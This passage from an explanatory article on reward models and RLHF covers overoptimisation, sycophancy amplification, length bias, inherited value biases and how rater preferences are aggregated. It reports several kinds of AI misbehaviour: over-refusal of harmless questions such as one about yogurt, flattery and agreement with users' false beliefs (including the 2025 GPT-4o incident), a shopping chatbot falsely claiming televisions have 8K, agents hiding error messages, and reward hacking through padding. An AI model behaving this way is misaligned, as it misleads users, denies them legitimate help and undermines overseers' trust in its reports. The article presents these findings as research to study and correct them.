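Here a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors overtake them. Each method has its own values of a and b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Because the gold model was a stand-in for people, the curves are better evidence of the pattern than of where human judges would notice a decline.

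The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and related methods, and quality often began to fall before training had gone through the comparisons once. Another approach is to combine several reward models so that a response has to satisfy all of them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that this makes reward models more robust but leaves blind spots that training can exploit. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same errors.

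*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that language models refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when their training gave heavy weight to harmlessness. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but another reward model, not used in training, gave them low scores. The problem didn't appear on a second set of prompts, which were harmful, so testing on that set alone would have missed it.

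### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, so developers try to ask about the most informative pairs. They often train several reward models and pick the pair on which the models' predictions differ most. Another method is to pick the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward model were known.

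Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. If both predict a 50% chance that the annotator will choose the first response in a pair, her answer is as uncertain as it can be, but it gives no information about which model is right. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10% for another pair, her answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which is right.

Calculating the gain requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead sample the models by adjusting a single network's parameters along a small set of directions. Their method matched or beat four alternatives at learning from few comparisons, and it ran faster, but they tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models.

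Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule for language. They looked for up to eight similar pairs to label next when their reward model's prediction differed from the human label, but only one when the prediction matched the label with 90% confidence.

These methods can neglect minorities because they usually assume that all annotators share one reward function. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones. After 100 comparisons, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Another comparison would barely change the estimate, so the algorithm selects other kinds of pairs without learning whether the same people always want more detail. If it also favours pairs that improve predictions for the average user, it will rarely select pairs that reveal needs few people have. Developers can reserve comparisons for particular groups and check accuracy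 separately for each, but they first have to know which groups matter.

### Replacing the annotator with a model

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model judges responses by written instructions. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, the instructions are a short list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. A model then picks the better of two responses, and Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices in place of human judgments about harmlessness. Other developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task, and reward a response according to how many criteria it meets.

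In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues reported that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and dialogue. But as Rawat points out, the resulting preferences no longer come from a sample of people. They depend on whoever wrote the principles and on the data that trained the AI judge.

Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Liu and colleagues argue that such checks can't capture more complex preferences, so developers still need reward models for those.

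Developers' reports from 2025 describe a mixture of feedback sources. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model combined automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic with reward models for general requests. Alibaba's Qwen3 report listed fixed rules, AI judges that compare a response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 named human feedback alongside constitutional AI. None of these documents gives the share of the reward that came from human comparisons, and practice may have changed since.

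Liu and colleagues give more detailed evidence of how much people improve the filtering of comparisons. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. People labelled a small set, and language models used those labels to filter the rest. In an early experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

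The gain depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a separate experiment, it was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two responses, 1.1 when they also had guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 when they followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and AI assistants. Many of the benchmarks reward factual accuracy, so the tools may have helped annotators find the correct answer more than express their preferences. These results come from one developer's 2025 system, and newer judges may need less help.

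Researchers also use human comparisons to test AI judges. In the dementia-care study, an AI judge agreed with the majority of raters on 81.3% of pairs; in the study of persuasive arguments, one agreed on 72%. Individual raters in the persuasion study agreed with each other much less often, but matching a majority vote is easier than matching another individual.

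## Biases that reward models learn and training strengthens

A reward model learns whatever helps predict raters' choices, including preferences they might reject if they noticed them. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if she stops exercising, and adds that she thinks it can. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score those answers higher, and a language model trained on the scores may wrongly tell her she is right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with or validating a user who needs correcting.

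### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a behaviour changes when developers train a model on a given reward. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Because RLHF reweights responses by exp(r/λ), with r the reward and λ the KL penalty, the average of g changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / average of exp(r/λ)

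Both the covariance and the average are over responses from the reference policy. The covariance is positive when responses that agree have a higher average exponentiated reward than those that don't.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses agree with a false belief and have a reward of 1, while the rest have a reward of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, exp(reward/λ) is 7.39 for the agreeing responses and 2.72 for the rest, and its average is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12. Its covariance with agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 0.98. Dividing 0.98 by 4.12 gives 0.24, so the share of agreeing responses rises from 30% to 54%.

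The preference behind this change is modest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. Stronger optimisation magnifies the effect of this gap further, raising the share of agreeing responses to 76% with λ = 0.25 and 98% with λ = 0.1.

Picking the best of several responses has a similar effect. With four responses, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, in which case an agreeing response scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a gap of 0.01 would distort the choice as much as a gap of 0.5.

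Training changes a model less if it rarely agreed with the false belief to begin with, unless optimisation is strong. If only 1% of the reference policy's responses agree, the share rises to 2.7% with λ = 0.5, but to 60% under the stronger optimisation of λ = 0.1.

Training can also make agreeing responses more common even when correcting responses have a higher average reward. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.15. With λ = 1, training reduces the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 24%. With λ = 0.25, it raises the share to 98% because it gives much more weight to the few agreeing responses with a reward of 3.

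A reward model learns the reward gap between agreement and correction from comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing response. This average can be negative even if raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each win 60% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the other 10% are so bad that they each win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher average reward.

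Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from factual tests and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

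They then had another model answer each prompt several times and kept the response that the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with the number of responses to choose from, and on the other prompts it fell. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same reward model to measure the preference for agreement and to pick the responses. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

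The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The agreeing and correcting responses followed different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content. One test question asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that seems mostly harmless. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

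λ × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) for agreeing responses and m₀ is the average for correcting ones. If the result is negative, there is nothing to correct. In the first example, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps the share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence.

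They did not test the penalty, although Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar agreement score. To use the penalty, developers would need to know which of the users' beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement. Training could exploit any systematic errors in the detector, much as it exploits errors in the reward model. The penalty also leaves the reference policy's own sycophancy in place.

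### Whether raters reward flattery

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This supported the simple explanation that models learn sycophancy from people who like flattery.

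However, agreement is often the right answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. A language model judged the validity of each user's claim and placed each response on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. On 99 test examples, the model matched human experts 93% of the time on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

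They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website who compare answers from different models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to study differences in values. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

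| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

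In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, as careful raters should. But in Chatbot Arena the margin in favour of agreement was largest for the invalid claims, which gives the simple explanation some support there. Higher stakes raised the margin from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

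The difference may be partly due to who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the correction is wrong. Visitors to Chatbot Arena rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. A direct test would have users and strangers rate the same responses.

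Shapira and colleagues (2026) explain how training affects a preference for agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) measure the size of that preference. Even the small margins in the table could matter after strong optimisation. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. If the responses differed only in agreeableness, this would correspond to a reward gap of about 0.35, and training with λ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of an agreeing response by about 35. In Community Alignment, the gap would be 0.10 and training would multiply the odds by 2.7.

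If raters reward agreement mainly when a claim is true, a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn to reward agreement with both. This would explain how raters can be mostly right while the reward models still favour agreement with a false belief on about a third of prompts. It remains a hypothesis, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the comparisons they graded. They suggest that developers check whether the claims in their data are valid and reweight the comparisons, so that models don't learn a general habit of agreeing from the valid claims.

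### A thumbs-up as a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first account of what had gone wrong, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account, published in early May, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

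According to OpenAI, this signal and several other changes had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably strengthened the effect.

A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, usually just after reading the answer, so it has the weakness described in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. Most users never press either button, so it also has the selection problem of any optional survey. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal and kept the other changes, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from that signal.

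OpenAI's usual tests had missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the model. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't detect that a model's advice has got worse if its answers have also become more pleasing.

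### Rubrics that reward agreement

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward sycophancy, because the judge's instructions can reintroduce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

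The researchers wrote a second rubric for each of the 20 values, giving priority to its opposite, and trained 40 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores, one for each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The gap of 2.95 points had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

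The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, as expected if optimisation magnifies a small bias. But a copy trained with a neutral judge already agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so emphasising a value added only 2 points to a large existing problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also searched 3,602 values for ones likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often developers' rubrics do.

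Some sycophancy arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of the user before her question, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. Changing the comparisons or the rubric may not be enough to prevent this, since the models saw the descriptions only when they answered.

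### Length and formatting

Raters with little time may reward long answers with headings and bullet points because they look thorough. The covariance formula also applies to length. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer responses, so that 100 extra words add 0.1 to the reward. If the reference policy's response lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words, training increases the average length by 10/λ words. With λ = 0.1, this slight preference makes responses 100 words longer on average.

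The preference for length in HH-RLHF seems slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that the preferred responses were on average 16 characters longer, or about three words. Length still helped predict the raters' choices. Giving a reward model the length of each response as a separate input raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, while a toxicity score raised it to 78%.

In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found much larger effects after training, reporting that longer responses accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF, as judged by an AI evaluator. This casts doubt on the evaluator as well as the training, because an evaluator that also scores longer responses higher will count padding as an improvement.

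Reward models can also favor some features more strongly than the people whose preferences they learned from. In 2025 Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues created pairs of responses in which one had more of a superficial feature, such as length, lists, jargon or flattery. Reward models scored that response higher in over 60% of pairs, and their rankings conflicted with human preferences in about 40%. Further training on examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature was labeled worse reduced the conflicts from 39.4% to 32.5%.

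Another correction adds style to the Bradley-Terry model itself:

log-odds of choosing x over y = quality gap + a × difference in length + b × difference in formatting

The analyst estimates a and b from the same votes and then ranks the models by quality alone. Chatbot Arena introduced a version of this in 2024 and found that length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold text. A similar idea works inside a reward model. In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture the effect of length, and then used only the other.

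These corrections assume that length has no value of its own. If longer answers are better because they contain more of what the user needs, a includes some of that benefit, and the correction unfairly favours short answers. Comparing a response with a padded version of itself avoids this problem, because the extra words add no information.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model affects which values the reward model favours.

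One study examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The prompts were 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible reply, rather than collecting a sample of answers. They then compared the ranks of agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), with those of communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Both groups came from a list that psychologists had validated.

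Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were 0.40–0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues describe as a medium effect. For the positive questions, the ten highest-scoring replies included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

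The ten models came from several developers who used different data, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the base models caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, with one model in each pair built on Llama 3.2 3B and the other on Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The same difference appeared. It was also present in the probabilities the two base models assigned to the words before any reward training, and even before their developers trained them to follow instructions.

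Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, larger datasets left smaller gaps, and it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. That amount was not enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

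A plausible explanation is that comparisons determine scores only for responses like those the raters saw. Few raters compare "freedom" with "love" as the greatest thing in the world, so the reward model's scores for such answers depend largely on what the base model learned earlier. The KL penalty can add to the effect. A developer who uses Llama for both the reward model and the reference policy rewards Llama's leanings and penalises the trained model for moving away from them.

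Researchers can check every one-word reply, but people rarely ask for one-word answers. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in replies of a few words. They did not measure how much the difference changes the full answers of a finished assistant, and the reward models they trained themselves were small. Even so, two developers who buy the same comparisons from the same raters can end up with different accounts of what people value.

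### What raters cannot see or foresee

Raters can also reward the wrong response because they lack information. Suppose an AI agent tries to install software and fails half the time. If it shows the error messages, a rater gives 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure, for an average of 0.5. If it hides the messages, a rater who assumes that no errors means success gives 1 point every time. Training then favours hiding errors, even though just as many installations fail. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that RLHF can lead to deceptive behaviour when raters see only part of what the system does.

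Sometimes the missing information only becomes available later. A shopper can say whether a chatbot's advice sounded good, but she won't know whether it *was* good until she has used what she bought. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if feedback comes after the consequences instead of before.

In the main test, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. A customer might need an 8K television and have three models to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. Buying nothing gave her a utility of 0, and buying a television without 8K gave −1. If she bought a suitable one, her utility was the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one was available for $400 gave 0.8.

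Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on feedback that customers gave straight after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose while the customers' true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. They trained another version on feedback given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. With this version, both satisfaction and utility rose.

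A language model also played the customers and gave all the feedback in training, so the researchers tested the finished chatbots on 200 people.

| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

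Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. The difference appeared once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements and could return it.

Even an imperfect simulation can remove the reward for misleading people, as long as its predictions don't depend on the chatbot's claims about the product. If it wrongly predicts that a certain television will break, the feedback will be wrong too, but the chatbot can't change that prediction by describing the television more favourably. Consistent errors in the simulation would still train the chatbot to give bad advice.

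Checking a television against a list of specifications is also much easier than simulating the effects of medical or career advice over several years. In the test with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a television that suited them.

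## Combining many raters into one reward

When developers fit a reward model, they pool comparisons from many people and treat them as one person's noisy choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". Actual raters often disagree because they want different things, so developers who fit a single reward are also settling those disagreements. If they fit a Bradley-Terry model, they settle them in the same way as Borda's voting rule.

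### Borda's rule inside the reward model

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which 60% of raters rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A. Raters always choose the response they rank higher. A is then chosen 60% of the time against B and 60% against C, while B is chosen 40% of the time against A and 100% against C. Averaging each response's win rates gives its Borda score, which is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B.

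The same thing happens with any set of raters, provided that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the two responses in each pair independently, and can give every response whatever reward fits best. At the best fit, a small change to the reward of a response y can't reduce the loss. This requires that

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of raters who choose y over z

where both averages are over randomly drawn rivals z. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for y, which rises with r(y). If a response counts as tying with itself, the formula for the left-hand side is the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was working on it decades before anyone trained a language model.

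In the example, the best fit puts B's reward 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 42% of raters will choose A over B, but 60% do. Training a language model on this reward magnifies the mistake. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives B 95% of the time.

B may still be the better choice, since no rater ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Suppose A is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to the other 40%, who value B at 1. B then has the higher average utility if A's supporters value B at more than a third. If they value it at less, they lose more in total from the compromise than the others gain. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. A reward model trained this way could prefer a poem that nobody minds to one that many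 people would love.

Many developers first reduce the answers for each pair to a majority vote. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule instead, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so this apparent data cleaning reverses the result and gives A the highest reward.

The proof also assumes that every response can have its own reward. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features that responses share. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that such a model can rank y below z even when every rater prefers y. The model uses one set of weights for all the comparisons, so it can get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit others that are more common or involve larger feature differences.

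More detailed features don't always lower a reward model's loss. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as alike, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from majority cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can fit these cycles, and more detailed features expose more of them. In tests on people's rankings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the lowest total loss.

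### Why average utility stays hidden

The usual argument for maximising average utility is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents it, the theorem assumes that both each user's and society's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also assumes that society treats users symmetrically and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of users' utilities. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those utilities.

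Developers could recover a single person's utilities from her comparisons, up to a constant, if she answered often enough and they knew her β. Gölz and colleagues show that this fails for a mixed population, even with unlimited data. They assume that each person chooses by her own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone and utilities between 0 and 1.

Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 responses. For 20% of people, one response is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For the other 80%, that response is worth nothing and each of the rest is worth 0.1. The first group chooses that response over any other 99% of the time. The second group chooses it 38% of the time, because a gap of 0.1 barely affects their choices. Overall, it wins 50% of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are also split evenly, since nobody prefers one to the other.

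The favourite has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response, but the data can't be used to tell it apart from the others. A developer can only guess which response it is, and will almost always guess wrong. This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows. The enthusiasts' gap is ten times as large as everyone else's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split.

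If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion ratio below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. The bound is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. It gets worse as people choose more reliably, because consistent choices contain less evidence of how strongly people feel. With two or more comparisons per person, a method could look for people who keep choosing the same unusual response. But the bound still applies to methods that rarely pick a response that loses to every other by a majority, which include RLHF.

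RLHF's own guarantee is weaker. Without a KL penalty, training moves all the probability to the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the ratio can then be roughly as large as β when β is large. Their upper limit was the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at β = 5. For Borda's rule applied to full rankings, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* lowered this to

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

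which is 5.1 at β = 5, or twice the unavoidable ratio. Copeland's rule has the same limit. So although taking the majority's verdict can change the winner, it doesn't change this worst-case guarantee.

### Comparisons of the wrong responses

These guarantees for RLHF assume that there is no KL penalty. With one, Gölz and colleagues found, it can do exponentially worse.

Their construction uses three responses. Suppose again that β = 5, and that people's utilities are as follows.

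| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is by far the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it and produces A and B half the time each. A moderate KL penalty then outweighs the benefit of switching to C, but still lets the model shift between A and B. The model should choose A, which has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for B. 71% of people would choose A over B.

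Now suppose the comparisons came from a different source, in which C appears 200 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the developer's information about A and B then comes from how often raters choose them over C. Raters choose B over C 3.6% of the time, because a few of them like B very much, and A over C only 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B higher than A, and training moves the language model towards B, even though B is worth less than a sixth as much as A. In a similar example with β = 10, the ratio between the two responses' values is about 500.

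*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, shows that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, where extreme scores are capped. In one representative range of KL penalties, the ratio grows roughly as β × B, where B limits the natural logarithm of how many times more or less common a response is in the comparisons than in the reference policy's output. A thousandfold difference gives a B of only 6.9. If the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, the ratio is at most a constant times β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

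The two papers are compatible. Developers can avoid the exponential loss by sampling pairs from the reference policy, as in the standard recipe. Reusing public comparisons of other models' responses is riskier, although *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Neither paper measures the ratio for an actual assistant.

### Paraphrases count as votes

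As in an election under Borda's rule, adding similar options can change which of two responses ranks higher. In the first example, suppose the language model writes four versions of A, and raters are split evenly between them. Each version gets 50% against the other three and 60% against B and C, for a Borda score of 0.54. B now faces A four times and C once, so its score falls to 0.52, which puts it below A even though no rater has changed their opinion of either.

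Language models often produce paraphrases, and how many end up in the data depends on how developers sample and filter responses. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to define. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the data. The four versions of A would then share the weight of one response, so B would be ahead again. This method requires developers to decide what counts as close. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose are nearly identical as text, but the dose could matter more to a patient than the rest of the answer.

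### Whose comparisons count

The reward also depends on who labels which pairs. Suppose the 60% who rank the responses A, B, C label only the pair A and B, while the other 40%, who rank them B, C, A, label the remaining two pairs. In the data, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. This cycle comes from how the developer assigned the pairs.

People who label more pairs also get more weight, because the loss weights each comparison equally. If 40 raters label 100 pairs each and 60 others label 20 each, the first 40 supply 77% of the data.

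Who takes part matters because people often disagree. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their responses. It links the ratings to details about each person, so researchers can test the effect of drawing raters from only part of the population. Kirk and colleagues found that the choice of raters affected which model ranked highest, and that relying on a narrow sample risked serving people outside it less well.

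The choice of responses can hide disagreement too. Before collecting Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If every response to a question about family duties puts the individual first, a rater who would put the family first can't show it. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write responses that differed from each other. Methods trained on comparisons of such responses learned people's differences better. But these responses are unlike what the model would normally write, so using them can create the kind of mismatch that Oko and colleagues warn about.

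### Training against rivals instead of a reward

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, instead of giving each response a single reward. They then look for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit can beat on average. They can get close to this policy by having the language model compete against versions of itself.

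In the first example, Nash learning always picks A, which beats both rivals. If three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by the same margin, Nash learning gives each one a third of the time. This avoids choosing a winner arbitrarily, but two users who ask the same question can get opposite answers.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case ratio. At β = 5, the chance that a person chooses a response worth u to her over one worth v exceeds 50% by at most 1.25u − 0.493v. The Nash policy at least ties with the policy that has the highest average utility, so averaging over people gives

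0 ≤ 1.25 × (Nash policy's average utility) − 0.493 × (best average utility)

The ratio is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, which matches the unavoidable ratio. This bound holds for any KL limit and any way of sampling the pairs, because the argument relies only on the policy not losing to the best one.

The guarantee is for the whole population, so a policy can satisfy it while serving a minority badly. Exact copies don't affect Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however small the difference. If everyone slightly prefers the near-copy, for example, the original loses all its probability.

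### Telling raters apart

Another approach is to model the differences between raters. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign that raters disagree, in which case developers can choose a cautious response. But the method doesn't identify who holds which view, and a wide range could also reflect the model's own uncertainty.

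Developers need more than one answer per person to tell disagreement from indifference. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. Asking for the best of three responses can also be enough, and how long people take to answer may show how strongly they feel. These results assume that preferences have a fairly simple form, such as a weighted sum of known features.

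Developers who know a user's preferences can give her a separate reward model. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from short answers and 0 from long ones, and the other half get the reverse. A single policy gives users an average utility of 0.5 at best, while a personalised one gives everyone 1. But most users supply few comparisons, and a model that knows more about a user can become more sycophantic.

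Personalisation is impossible when one decision affects many people. A hospital can't allocate the same kidney by each patient's own rule.

### Protecting the people who lose out

Maximising the average reward across raters can leave a small group badly off. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which estimates a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest average reward.

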